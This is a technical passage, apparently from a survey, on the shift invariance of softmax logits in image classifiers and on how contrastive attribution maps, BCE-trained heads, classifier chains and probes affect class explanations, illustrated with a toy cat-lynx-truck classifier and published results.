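| Negative | Weighted | 0.137 | 0.199 |

The relative probability moved in the right direction both times with weighted maps, but with single-class maps it rose even when only the regions marked as evidence against the species remained. In the original experiment, it rose slightly more with those regions than with the positive ones. Blurring most of a bird may remove the details that distinguish the two species and bring their relative probabilities closer to 0.5. If so, the rise from 0.288 to 0.461 is weak evidence for the single-class maps.

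Single-class maps did worst on birds. In the original experiment on photographs of cars, keeping the positive regions raised the second class's score from 0.279 to 0.552 with single-class Grad-CAM maps and to 0.830 with weighted ones.

Eriksson and colleagues also reproduced a second experiment, which changed every pixel of ImageNet photographs slightly in the direction of a gradient. Weighted and strongest-rival gradients raised the probability of the correct class and the network's accuracy. Gradients of the logit, with or without the plain average subtracted, mainly raised the logit. To get these results, Eriksson and colleagues had to correct an equation in the original paper and let each pixel change by up to 0.003, instead of the published 0.001. Wang and Wang confirmed that they had used 0.003.

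Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the appearance of the heat maps, finding much larger negative areas than in the original pictures. In all the images they show, the ordinary Grad-CAM maps had more negative than positive area, whereas Wang and Wang had claimed the opposite. The discrepancy may come from how the maps were drawn, which the original paper did not describe. Attempts to extend the method to vision transformers, which mix information between distant parts of the image, also had limited success. Most of the transformer's Grad-CAM maps, contrastive or not, seemed unrelated to the image. A method that traces the transformer's attention back through its layers worked better.

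As Eriksson and colleagues point out, the weighted maps follow the gradient of the probability, which is what the tests measure, so their good results are unsurprising. The results are good evidence that single-class maps fail to separate similar classes, but weaker evidence that weighted maps are the best way to separate them, especially as Wang and Wang did not compare weighted maps with other leading contrastive methods.

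The advantage also nearly disappeared when one class dominated. On bird images whose second most likely class had a probability below 10%, keeping the positive regions left the top class at 0.981 with single-class maps and 0.979 with weighted ones. The values for negative regions still differed somewhat, at 0.442 for single-class maps and 0.351 for weighted ones. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the many weak rivals largely cancel each other out. They add that a comparison can still be useful when the network is confidently wrong, since the user can ask why it did not choose the correct class.

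### Competition at each pixel

Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, compare classes without subtracting their maps. Their method, VAR (Visualizing Actually Relevant features), has three steps:

1. Compute an ordinary attribution map A_k for each class in a chosen set.
2. At each pixel, apply a softmax to the classes' attributions, M_c = exp(A_c / 0.1) / Σ_k exp(A_k / 0.1).
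3. Multiply A_c by M_c, and set the result to zero wherever M_c does not exceed an equal share by at least 0.01.

Dividing by 0.1 magnifies small differences. If the attributions of two classes differ by 0.3 at a pixel, the class with the higher attribution gets about 20 times the share of the other.

Applying the formula directly to the toy attributions splits the fur equally between cat and lynx, leaving each with a value of 1. Lynx gets nearly all of the ear tufts, with a value of 3, while cat gets zero. Subtracting the lynx map from the cat map would give 0 for fur and -2 for tufts. VAR therefore keeps features that two classes share, which Walter and colleagues consider its main advantage over subtraction. But it does not show that the ear tufts count against "cat".

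VAR also removes only part of the ambiguity from shift invariance. Adding the same map to every class leaves the shares unchanged, but the last step multiplies them by the original attributions, which change. Subtracting 2 from every tuft weight in the toy classifier lowers the value of tufts for lynx from 3 to 1, although the predictions are identical. VAR also only loosely resembles the classifier's own softmax, because the network adds up the evidence from the whole image before comparing the classes.

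Walter and colleagues tested the method on 12,500 grids of four ImageNet images, using the grid pointing game. The table shows how much of the positive attribution fell on the right tile in two of the networks:

| Method | ResNet50 | ResNet50 with VAR | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
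| Input times gradient | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

Guided backpropagation improved most, even though its maps barely change from class to class. The small differences between the maps evidently contain information about where each class is, and VAR magnifies those differences. VAR does not make the maps faithful in other respects, because guided backpropagation still discards negative gradients throughout the network.

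The test also gave VAR a considerable advantage, because it always compared the four classes in the grid. A user with an ordinary photograph would not know which classes to include. Walter and colleagues suggest using the most probable classes plus the least probable one, or just the single most probable and the least probable. On photographs of everyday scenes, where they again compared the labelled classes, the share of attribution on the right object rose by only 0.04 on average for ResNet50.

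Insertion tests showed little benefit. Scores rose by 0.01 or 0.02 on ResNet50. On the vision transformer they stayed the same for two methods and fell by 0.03 to 0.06 for three others when the test tracked the softmax probability. Walter and colleagues argue that insertion gives higher scores to maps that cover the whole object, while VAR picks out distinguishing parts, such as the handle that separates a coffee mug from a beer glass. This is plausible, but it means the evidence for VAR comes mostly from localisation.

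A revised version, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It covers 18 attribution methods and seven network architectures, up from five and six. It reports up to twofold improvements on benchmarks including the grid pointing game, and identifies the use of single logits as a main reason attribution maps highlight irrelevant regions.

### Pairwise maps that determine the probability

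The ContrastiveCAMs of Setpal and Liu are pairwise differences between HiResCAM maps. For classes k and r, the map is C_(k,r) = A_k - A_r. The proof that these maps are unaffected by a common shift takes one line. If someone adds the same map M to every class, then:

(A_k + M) - (A_r + M) = A_k - A_r

Setpal and Liu call this property uniqueness, but networks with identical predictions can have different pairwise maps. The evidence for "lynx" over "cat" might be in the ears for one network and in the tail for another, even if the total evidence is the same.

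They also prove that the full set of pairwise maps for a class determines its probability. With a linear final layer and no bias, each HiResCAM map adds up to its class's logit, so each pairwise map adds up to a margin. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(z_k) gives:

p_k = 1 / Σ_r exp(-(sum of C_(k,r) over all locations))

For "cat" in the toy example, the sums are 0 against itself, -2 against lynx and 3 against truck, so the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(2) + exp(-3)) = 0.119, as before. If a cell of the final feature map is zero in all the pairwise maps, it contributes nothing to any margin and does not affect the probability. The corresponding part of the photograph may still matter, because the earlier layers also use it to compute neighbouring cells.

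A network with a thousand classes has 999 rivals per class, so Setpal and Liu also define an average map, which subtracts the mean of all the classes' maps from the class's own map. This single map is easier to read but no longer determines the probability. For "cat" in the toy image, it adds up to 3 - 8/3 = 0.33. If the logits of lynx and truck were both 2.5, it would still add up to 0.33, but the probability of "cat" would be 0.452 instead of 0.119.

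Setpal and Liu built their training loss on the pairwise maps, penalising any contribution from the background to the margin between the correct class and a rival. With this loss, accuracy on ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds rose from 74.8% to 75.8%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 82.9% to 81.9%. Two earlier training methods that use ordinary class maps scored 73.8% and 74.8% on the replaced backgrounds. Setpal and Liu suspect that the arbitrary shift in those maps largely explains the lower scores. The results are consistent with this, but the methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pairwise maps.

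### From pixels to concepts

A heat map that highlights a beagle's head does not show whether the network responded to the ears, the colouring or something else. Concept-based methods address this by finding recurring patterns in a network's activations and illustrating each with image crops. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) applies such a method to the margin between two classes. It decomposes the activations just before the final layer of a ResNet50 into ten concepts per class, then uses integrated gradients to calculate how much each concept contributes to the margin.

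In one example, Visser and colleagues compared the beagle with the English foxhound, two breeds the network often confuses. A concept that ranked high for "beagle" by the usual single-class measure hardly affected the choice between the two breeds, while another concept from the beagle set strongly favoured "foxhound". They then separated each concept's contribution into its effects on the beagle and foxhound logits. Several concepts raised both logits by large amounts that partly cancelled, which suggests that they represent features common to hounds or dogs. More of the concepts clearly favoured "beagle" when the comparison was with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often.

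This separation retains information that the margin hides, but it brings back the ambiguity of single logits. In the toy comparison of cat with lynx, the contributions are:

| Feature | Through the cat logit | Through the lynx logit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | -2 | 0 |
| Ear tufts | 1 | -3 | -2 |
| Ear tufts, with 2 subtracted from every tuft weight | -1 | -1 | -2 |

In the original classifier, ear tufts appear to count for both "cat" and "lynx", but more strongly for "lynx". After the shift, they appear to count against "cat" and for "lynx". The predictions determine only the total of -2.

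To check their rankings, Visser and colleagues removed the two highest-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This changed the margin in the expected direction by more than removing random concepts. It also had more effect than removing concepts ranked by single-class importance, especially for concepts that favoured the rival. As in the blurring experiment, the test measures the same quantity that the method explains. The concepts were not specific to the pair. Removing the top ones for "beagle" against "foxhound" also changed how strongly the network favoured dogs or carnivores in general. Since the concepts came only from images of the target class, they may omit features found mainly in the rival.

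Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, give an example where the single-class explanation failed. Their method explains a class with six image crops. To test the explanation, they join the crops into one picture and feed it back to the network, which should recognise the class if the crops show the features it uses. The crops for "Alaskan Malamute" got a probability of only 0.14 for that breed, compared with 0.37 for "Eskimo dog" and 0.16 for "Siberian husky". They then selected new crops using a linear classifier trained to separate activations typical of Malamutes from those typical of huskies, and the probability of "Malamute" rose to 0.50. This is only one pair of classes, but the test measures more than the separation between those two that the method was designed to find, because the probability also depends on the network's scores for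 all the other classes.

### Shapley compositions

All the comparisons so far reduce the rivals to one class or one average. Noé and colleagues instead give each feature a contribution to the whole probability distribution. They call this contribution a Shapley composition, and like the distribution, it is a list of K positive numbers that sum to one.

Multiplying two such lists entry by entry and rescaling the result to sum to one replaces addition in the usual Shapley formula. The uniform list, with 1/K in every place, serves as zero because multiplying by it and rescaling leaves the other list unchanged. Subtraction becomes division, and averaging becomes a geometric mean followed by rescaling.

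For the toy image, with zero standing for a missing feature, the contributions are:

| | Cat | Lynx | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Contribution of fur | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 |
| Contribution of ear tufts | 0.114 | 0.844 | 0.042 |
| Product, rescaled | 0.119 | 0.876 | 0.006 |

Fur favours cat and lynx equally over truck, and ear tufts favour lynx over cat and truck. The table keeps both the feature that cat and lynx share and the one that separates them. The order of the features makes no difference here, because multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding logits, and the toy logits are additive. Adding the same amount to every logit also makes no difference, because the rescaling removes it.

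Noé and colleagues prove that, under these operations, Shapley compositions are the only contributions that satisfy the standard conditions for Shapley values, adapted to distributions. The contributions must combine to turn the average prediction into the actual one, features with identical effects must get identical contributions, and a combination of models must have the corresponding combination of contributions. Multiplying contributions suits softmax classifiers because it preserves every margin, but the proof does not show that multiplication is the right way to combine them.

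The drawback is that each feature now has K - 1 independent numbers instead of one. With three classes, Noé and colleagues draw the contributions as arrows in a plane. For an iris that the classifier correctly identified as versicolor, the arrows for petal width and petal length were the longest, at 1.27 and 1.02, while those for sepal width and length measured 0.36 and 0.28. Four classes need a three-dimensional plot, and problems with more classes need bar charts or a selection of comparisons between groups of classes.

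A reader who wants a single number for one class can measure how far an arrow points in that class's direction, but this is equivalent to the plain-average comparison and has the same weakness. A score near zero does not imply that a feature leaves the class's probability unchanged, although Noé and colleagues interpret petal length's score of about 0.01 for the species virginica that way. Suppose a feature multiplies the weight of versicolor by 4, divides that of setosa by 4 and leaves that of virginica unchanged. Its score for virginica is exactly zero, but if the three species start with equal probabilities, it lowers the probability of virginica from 0.33 to 0.19.

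Noé and colleagues present their examples as illustrations. The computation grows with the number of features, as it does for ordinary Shapley values. Their estimation method also assumes the features are independent. For handwritten digits, they first reduced the 64 pixels to six features.

### The case against comparing

A contrastive explanation can mislead readers about what the network recognises. Fur correctly gets zero in the comparison of cat with lynx, but it still helps the classifier tell either animal from a truck. Walter and colleagues object to subtraction for this reason. Comparing each animal with truck can recover the missing information, since fur favours both cat and lynx over truck by 2, and no shift can change those margins.

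The result also depends on the choice of rival. In the toy example, ear tufts count against "cat" by 2 when the rival is lynx, but for "cat" by 1 when the rival is truck. An implausible rival can make the comparison pointless. The map against truck, for instance, is identical to the map of the cat logit alone. Some methods choose rivals automatically. CWOX, for example, takes them from learned clusters of classes that the network tends to confuse, but *CASE* (2025) warns that relying on these clusters may make the method brittle.

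The same issue arises when an explanation compares one example with a group of others. *DiffCAM* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that predicts whether students pass or fail. Ordinary class activation maps attribute one student's predicted failure mainly to the writing score. A comparison with students in the "pass" group attributes it mainly to the reading score. Both explanations can be correct, but someone advising the student would need to know which comparison produced the explanation.

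Contrastive maps may also be worse at locating objects. Wang and Wang conclude from their experiments that logit maps localise better, while probability maps focus on the differences between classes, so they recommend choosing between them by purpose. Walter and colleagues found that comparing classes greatly improved localisation, but the two results are compatible. In a grid of four images, the rivals are mostly in other tiles, so comparing classes removes attribution from the wrong places. When a photograph shows one bird and the rivals are species that look much like it, the comparison removes attribution from much of the bird itself.

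## Does training separate yes-or-no outputs solve the problem?

Contrastive explanations subtract the rival classes' scores after training. The alternative is to train the classifier so that each logit means something by itself. This approach gives each class a sigmoid output and replaces the usual cross-entropy (CE) loss with binary cross-entropy (BCE), which adds up one yes-or-no loss for each of the K classes. BCE is common in multilabel tasks, but researchers increasingly use it in multiclass tasks too, where the classifier still chooses the class with the highest logit.

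### Judging each logit against zero

For an image whose correct class is y, the two losses are:

CE = log(1 + Σ_(j≠y) exp(z_j - z_y))

BCE = log(1 + exp(-z_y)) + Σ_(j≠y) log(1 + exp(z_j))

CE contains only differences between logits, so a shift common to all of them cancels. BCE compares each logit with zero. It is low when the correct class's logit is well above zero and all the others are well below. If the correct label for the toy image is lynx, subtracting the same amount from every logit has these effects:

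| Amount subtracted | Logits for cat, lynx and truck | CE | BCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 5, 0 | 0.13 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 1, 3, -2 | 0.13 | 1.49 |
| 4 | -1, 1, -4 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| 6 | -3, -1, -6 | 0.13 | 1.36 |

BCE is lowest when the amount is about 4, where the three sigmoid outputs sum to one. It therefore penalises evidence that all classes share. If sharp focus added 1 to every logit, CE would not change, but BCE would fall for the correct class and rise for all the others.

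The gradients differ in the same way. *Random Feature Representation Boosting* (2025) shows that the derivative with respect to logit z_k is p_k - y_k for CE and sigmoid(z_k) - y_k for BCE, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest.

| Class | CE gradient | BCE gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.119 | 0.953 |
| Lynx (correct) | -0.124 | -0.007 |
| Truck | 0.006 | 0.500 |

Training moves each logit against its gradient. The CE gradients sum to zero, so they do not push the average logit up or down, while the BCE gradients sum to about 1.45 and push it down. CE barely changes the truck logit, which is already far below the lynx logit. BCE lowers it much more, because truck's logit of 0 still means even odds.

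Li, Xiao and Shen (2025), in *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning*, demonstrated the free shift in trained networks. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, starting the final layer's biases at averages from 0 to 10 and applying no weight decay to them. With CE, the biases ended up almost where they started. With BCE, wherever the biases started, they settled at values that separated the scores of correct classes from those of incorrect ones.

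On ImageNet, Li and colleagues also measured how well a single threshold for all images separates correct classes from incorrect ones. A ResNet50 scored 34.5% on this measure after fine-tuning with CE and 66.9% with BCE, although its ordinary accuracy was nearly the same (76.7% and 77.1%). A logit of 3 is therefore much easier to interpret in a network trained with BCE.

### Rivals inside a single logit

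A sigmoid output trained on all the classes still depends on the other classes, because their images are its negative examples. Suppose a fraction q of the images that look a certain way show cats. For those images, an output of s for cat has an average loss of -q log(s) - (1 - q) log(1 - s), which is lowest at s = q. The best cat logit is therefore log(q / (1 - q)), the log-odds of cat. In a softmax classifier, computing these log-odds requires all the logits.

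For example, suppose that in the training images cats have fur but no ear tufts, lynxes have both and trucks have neither. The smallest weights that put every logit at least 1 away from zero, on the correct side, are:

| Output | Fur | Ear tufts | Bias | Logit with both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | -2 | -1 | -1 |
| Lynx | 0 | 2 | -1 | 1 |
| Truck | -2 | 0 | 1 | -1 |

Ear tufts now count against "cat" in the cat logit itself. Adding 2 to every tuft weight would make the cat output give a wrong answer for lynxes.

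This is an improvement, but the log-odds still do not show which rival is ahead. If the log-odds contain interactions between features, as they did for the original toy classifier, a linear output can only approximate them. BCE fixes the values of the logits on images like those in the training set, but not their gradients, which small, rapid oscillations in the logit could still distort.

### New heads on frozen networks

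In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) tested how much the loss affects attribution maps. They froze the backbones of trained image networks and trained only new classification heads, with either CE or BCE, so both heads on a given backbone received the same features.

Gairola and colleagues also constructed two linear heads whose weights differ by the same vector for every class. The two heads have the same cross-entropy loss and make the same predictions on every image. But their layer-wise relevance propagation maps scored 65.7% and 11.9% on the grid pointing game. An evenly spread map would score 11.1% in the 3-by-3 grids of the paper's main experiments, so a change that doesn't affect predictions can reduce a good score to about chance level.

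The main comparison used ResNet-50 backbones with several kinds of training. MoCov2, BYOL and DINO learn from images without labels, and CLIP learns to match images with captions. The study also included B-cos networks, whose special layers let the network's computation for an image be summarised as one linear map, which then serves as the explanation. The grid scores, in percent, were:

| Backbone training | Relevance propagation, CE | Relevance propagation, BCE | B-cos, CE | B-cos, BCE |
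|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCov2 | 50 | 80 | 48 | 81 |
| BYOL | 48 | 66 | 43 | 71 |
| DINO | 52 | 92 | 43 | 80 |
| CLIP | 19 | 51 | not reported | not reported |
| Supervised | 9 | 32 | 15 | 87 |

Integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered images, also improved for every kind of backbone training. Score-CAM, a class activation method that masks the image instead of using gradients, gained between 2 and 17 points. On the conventional supervised network, input times gradient rose from 10% to 18% and Grad-CAM from 16% to 42%, but neither showed a consistent gain on conventional networks trained without labels. Guided backpropagation gave mixed results.

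Gains were smaller for most methods on vision transformers. One method that traces relevance through the attention layers gained 4 to 16 points. Another, attention rollout, gained 0.4 to 4.8 points, which is odd because it multiplies attention matrices from the backbone that the two heads share. The choice of images may explain the difference, because Gairola and colleagues built separate grids for each model from the images it classified correctly and most confidently. This may also explain small gains elsewhere, but probably not gains of 20 to 40 points.

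Their other tests gave weaker support:

- **Bounding boxes.** On ordinary ImageNet photographs, they measured how much positive attribution fell inside the box around the object. BCE heads did better in 11 of 12 cases for B-cos ResNets and 9 of 12 for conventional ones, with the largest gains for small objects. On conventional transformers most changes were below 2 points.
- **Pixel deletion.** They removed the least important pixels first, which should hardly affect the prediction. BCE made predictions more stable for most methods on B-cos networks. On conventional networks, only relevance propagation improved consistently.
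- **Concentration.** Relevance propagation and B-cos maps became more compact. Integrated gradients barely changed, and Grad-CAM maps became more diffuse on two of the three conventional backbones trained without labels.

The BCE heads changed accuracy only slightly. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.3 points on ResNets trained without labels and rose by 0.1 and 1.3 points on the two supervised ResNets. On transformers, the change ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.8.

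Gairola and colleagues suggest that shift invariance explains why CE heads do worse, and their training procedure makes this plausible. Plain gradient descent keeps the average of the classes' weight vectors fixed, but they used Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately, so the updates need not cancel across classes. They also applied no weight decay to the heads. Their explanation could be tested directly by subtracting the average weight vector from the trained CE head, which changes no prediction, and measuring how much of the gap closes. Any remaining gap would come from other differences between the heads, such as how strongly each loss pushes down the scores of classes that are already far behind.

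Better localisation does not necessarily mean greater faithfulness. A CE head and a BCE head are different classifiers, and a scattered map may accurately describe a CE logit that responds to the whole image. Changing the loss mainly improves the logit being explained, not the explanation method.

### Heads with several layers

A linear head may be unable to separate classes that share features in a frozen backbone. Gairola and colleagues therefore also used BCE to train heads with two or three layers. They recommend building these heads from B-cos layers, in which each unit multiplies its usual weighted sum by a power of the cosine similarity between its input and its weights. Each unit responds weakly unless its input closely matches its weights, which encourages the weights to align with features of the class.

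With integrated gradients on conventional backbones, moving from a linear head to a three-layer B-cos head had these effects:

| Backbone training | Accuracy (%) | Grid score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MoCov2 | 66.9 to 71.3 | 69 to 83 |
| BYOL | 69.3 to 72.1 | 83 to 85 |
| DINO | 70.6 to 73.1 | 70 to 89 |

Ordinary multi-layer heads also raised accuracy but often lowered the grid score, so extra capacity alone does not make maps more specific to a class. On COCO and VOC, two datasets of photographs that each contain several labelled objects, both kinds of deeper head usually improved classification and the share of attribution inside the right box. Results with Grad-CAM were again inconsistent. All the heads on these two datasets used BCE, so these results provide no evidence about the choice of loss.

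### A separate branch for the maps

Some users may not want to replace a softmax classifier that works well. In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh keep it and add a sigmoid head for explanations. The new head has the same architecture as the softmax head but new weights, which they train with BCE while the backbone and softmax head stay frozen. The softmax head chooses the class, and any class activation method then computes a map for that class from the sigmoid head. They set negative weights to zero before combining the feature maps.

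Each training image is a positive example for one class and a negative example for all the others, so the loss gives the positive term C - 1 times the weight of each negative term, where C is the number of classes. With this weight, the best logit is the log-odds plus log(C - 1), so a logit of zero means a probability of 1/C instead of one half. Grad-CAM on VGG-16 located 45% of ImageNet objects correctly with the extra weight and 9% without it.

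To test the maps, they multiplied each photograph by its map and measured how far the class's score fell. Lower is better:

| Network and method | Birds, softmax | Birds, sigmoid | Cars, softmax | Cars, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CAM | 45.4% | 37.2% | 31.5% | 43.6% |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 38.9% | 35.7% | 56.1% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, CAM | 44.2% | 13.9% | 48.9% | 3.8% |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 46.4% | 19.1% | 29.5% | 3.7% |

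Across five methods, two networks and two datasets, the drop became smaller in 17 of 20 comparisons. Some of the improvements are large, but maps that cover more of the image do better on this test, since a map with the value 1 everywhere would cause no drop. Oh and Noh report that their maps tend to cover more of the object.

Oh and Noh's object localisation results on ImageNet were mixed. Grad-CAM rose from 37.0% to 44.7% on VGG-16 but fell from 41.1% to 40.3% on ResNet-50. For plain CAM on ResNet-50, the sigmoid branch scored 39.8% with its negative weights and 49.4% without them, compared with 47.7% for the softmax map. The CAM improvement therefore depended on discarding negative evidence, although one of the stated aims was to restore the meaning of the sign. Oh and Noh did not report softmax maps with the negative weights removed, so it is unclear how much BCE contributed.

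The larger problem is that the sigmoid branch has no influence on the softmax prediction. Suppose the original toy weights are the softmax head and the weights trained on yes-or-no answers are the sigmoid branch. For the image with both features, the margin of lynx over cat is made up as follows:

| Head | Fur | Ear tufts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax head | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sigmoid branch | -2 | 4 | 2 |

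Both heads prefer "lynx" by the same amount, but fur is irrelevant in one and counts for "cat" in the other. A map from the sigmoid branch shows which shared features a separate lynx detector would use. This can help locate the lynx in the photograph, but it does not explain why the softmax head chose "lynx". The fidelity test does not establish that the map explains this choice, because Oh and Noh do not specify which head supplied the score. If the sigmoid branch supplied it, the test measured faithfulness to that branch, not to the classifier that made the decision. Gairola and colleagues avoid this problem by explaining the head that makes the prediction.

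### Rivals still decide the answer

When a classifier with sigmoid outputs must choose one class, it picks the class with the highest logit. For an animal with an unusually thick coat (fur at 2, ear tufts at 0.9), the weights trained on yes-or-no answers give logits of 1.2 for cat, 0.8 for lynx and -3 for truck. The sigmoid for lynx is 0.69, so that output alone would count as a yes, but the classifier chooses "cat".

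An explanation of the lynx logit attributes 1.8 to the ear tufts and nothing to the fur. But "lynx" lost because the fur added 4 to the cat logit, and only the margin between the two logits shows this. BCE does make the margin easier to interpret, because its loss determines how each feature's effect is divided between the two logits, whereas under softmax that division is arbitrary.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that such cases are common. Their ResNet50, trained with BCE, chose the correct class for 77.1% of ImageNet images, but a single threshold could separate the correct class from all others for only 66.9%. For about a tenth of the images, then, comparing the classes' outputs gave the right answer but applying a shared threshold did not.

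The outputs are not independent mechanisms either. If the backbone is frozen, BCE does train each linear output separately. If the whole network learns, the outputs influence one another through the features. *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (2026) gives the BCE gradient for the shared feature vector h. Leaving out scaling factors, it is:

∂BCE/∂h = -(1 - s_y) w_y + Σ_(j≠y) s_j w_j

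Here s_j is the sigmoid output for class j and w_j is its weight vector. For the original toy image, labelled lynx, the coefficient is only -0.007 on the lynx vector, but 0.953 on the cat vector and 0.500 on the truck vector. The update to the features therefore comes almost entirely from the terms that lower the cat and truck outputs. A map for lynx computed later depends on layers that this update helped to shape.

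Sharing a small set of features also restricts which answers can occur together. *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* shows that a classifier with two features, three labels and no biases can predict at most 6 of the 8 possible label combinations, whatever its weights.

### Labels that occur together

In multilabel tasks, no class has to win, so separate outputs seem a natural fit. The difficulty is that labels can depend on each other. Suppose that one photograph contains a blurred shape that may be a cat and, elsewhere, an unrelated shape that may be a truck. A second, very dark photograph shows either a cat asleep on a truck or an empty street. In both photographs, each label has a probability of 0.5:

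| Labels present | Unrelated shapes | Cat on a truck, or empty street |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Cat only | 0.25 | 0 |
| Truck only | 0.25 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Total for cat | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total for truck | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A perfectly trained network with one sigmoid output per label gives 0.5 and 0.5 for both photographs. These outputs do not represent the difference between the photographs, so no explanation of them can reveal it, even one that covers both labels at once. BCE adds the labels' losses, which is the same as multiplying their probabilities, so it treats the labels as independent once the image is known. For the dark photograph, this gives a probability of 0.25 that both labels are present, when the true figure is 0.5.

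Under softmax, an explanation of the cat logit that leaves out lynx omits information that is still in the network's other logits, and a contrastive explanation can recover it. With independent sigmoid outputs, however, a better explanation cannot recover the joint probability of the labels, so the user needs a different model. The hidden layers may contain clues about which labels go together, but the outputs do not include them.

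*On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification* (Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes this conditional dependence, which remains once the input is known, from marginal dependence across a whole dataset. Separate outputs can reproduce marginal dependence. For example, if cats often sit on trucks, many photographs will show both, and each output can recognise its own object.

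*Multi-Label Classification for Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2024) gives an example from language, with labels for how two pieces of text are related. A model that predicted each label separately still produced pairs of labels at nearly the same frequencies as in the data, but it could not distinguish texts that were both "Purpose" and "Manner" from texts that were only one of them. Realistic frequencies of label pairs are therefore not evidence that a model can identify which labels belong together in a particular case.

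Whether conditional dependence matters depends on how errors are counted. Suppose the correct answer has a 40% chance of being neither cat nor truck, a 30% chance of being cat alone and a 30% chance of being both. Cat then has a 60% chance of being correct and truck 30%, so separate decisions give "cat" alone. This minimises the expected number of wrong labels (Hamming loss), at 0.7 compared with 0.9 for predicting neither. But "cat" alone is exactly right only 30% of the time, while "neither" is right 40% of the time, so "neither" is the better prediction if the whole set must be correct (subset 0/1 loss). *A Flexible Class of Dependence-Aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (Hüllermeier et al., 2022) treats these two losses as the extremes of a family that gives different importance to combinations of labels.

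### Classifier chains

Classifier chains can represent conditional dependence. As Read, Pfahringer and colleagues (2019), in *Classifier Chains*, describe, they link binary classifiers so that the predictions for some labels become input features for others. With two labels, the chain uses the identity:

P(cat, truck | image) = P(cat | image) × P(truck | image, cat)

For the dark photograph, the cat classifier outputs 0.5. The truck classifier then outputs 1 if the cat label is present and 0 if it is absent, which gives the correct joint probabilities.

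The explanation now depends on the order of the chain. With cat first, the truck classifier's answer for the dark photograph comes entirely from the cat label, so an attribution method would assign nothing to the pixels unless it also traced the cat prediction back to the image. If truck came first, the cat classifier's answer would come entirely from the truck label. The joint probabilities are the same in both orders, so we can't learn anything about cats or trucks from the direction of the explanation.

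Chains also have practical drawbacks. *Tree-Based Dynamic Classifier Chains* (2021) notes that label order affects performance in practice, although in theory it should not, and that finding the most probable combination is feasible only up to about 15 labels, which already allow 32,768 combinations. *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification* (2019) examines how an early mistake can spread to later labels. *Classifier Chain Networks for Multi-Label Classification* (2024) trains the whole chain jointly and proposes a measure for detecting conditional dependence, which could help users decide whether they need a chain. *Multilabel Classification with R Package mlr* (2017) points out that chaining cannot improve predictions if the labels are independent.

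The benefits of modelling dependence can be modest even when labels do occur together. *Error Understanding in Program Code* (2026) compared a plain head with one that lets the labels interact before classification. The interacting head ranked labels slightly better but did not improve F1, a standard measure of the final yes-or-no decisions. Most of the dependence in the data came from a few frequent pairs.

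### Explaining several labels at once

Most explanations of multilabel classifiers still treat each label as a separate binary problem. In *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, White (2026) proposes a surrogate (a simpler model that imitates a classifier's predictions) that covers all labels together. His method, FLEX, compares the average features of examples with and without each label, then adjusts for how the features vary together. It estimates this variation once, from all labels pooled, so that the explanations of rare labels can also use data from common ones.

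White tested FLEX on five datasets and six kinds of classifier, including random forests and nearest neighbours but no deep networks. For random forests, the pooled version approximated the classifier's predictions better than separate estimates did on four of the five datasets. The largest gain was on emails with 53 possible labels, where pooling raised the chance of ranking a positive prediction above a negative one from 0.81 to 0.99. Separate estimates did better, at 0.999 against 0.980, on a genetics dataset whose labels had distinct features. White measured these figures on the examples he used to fit the surrogates, so they may overstate how well either version would do on new data.

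Pooling makes the explanations more stable but does not explain how the labels depend on each other. FLEX still gives each label its own weights, without conditioning on the other labels, so it could not distinguish the two photographs in the cat and truck example.

*HyperLabel* (2026) builds connections between labels into the classifier itself and displays them as a map. For one news article, the map links "wheat" and "castor-oil" to other farm commodities. It also shows a weaker link for "nkr", the Norwegian krone, and "platinum". The paper attributes this to the two appearing together in financial news. The map describes something the model computes, but one plausible example does not show how much the links affect the model's predictions. A stronger test would be to remove a link and check whether the predicted combination of labels changes.

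## What do class-by-class readings show inside the network?

Attribution maps describe how an output depends on the input. Researchers also study the layers in between, often one class at a time. They train a probe for a class, decompose the weights that produce its logit, or divide that logit among the network's components. The arithmetic can be exact, but the class the network predicts still depends on the other classes' logits.

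### One probe per class

To train one-versus-rest probes, a researcher runs labelled examples through the network, saves the activations h of one layer, and fits a separate logistic classifier for each class:

P(class k | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(w_k · h + b_k)))

The probe for class k is trained with examples of that class as positives and all others as negatives. The network's weights stay fixed, as with the BCE-trained classification heads, but the probe only measures what a layer contains and is not used to make the network's predictions.

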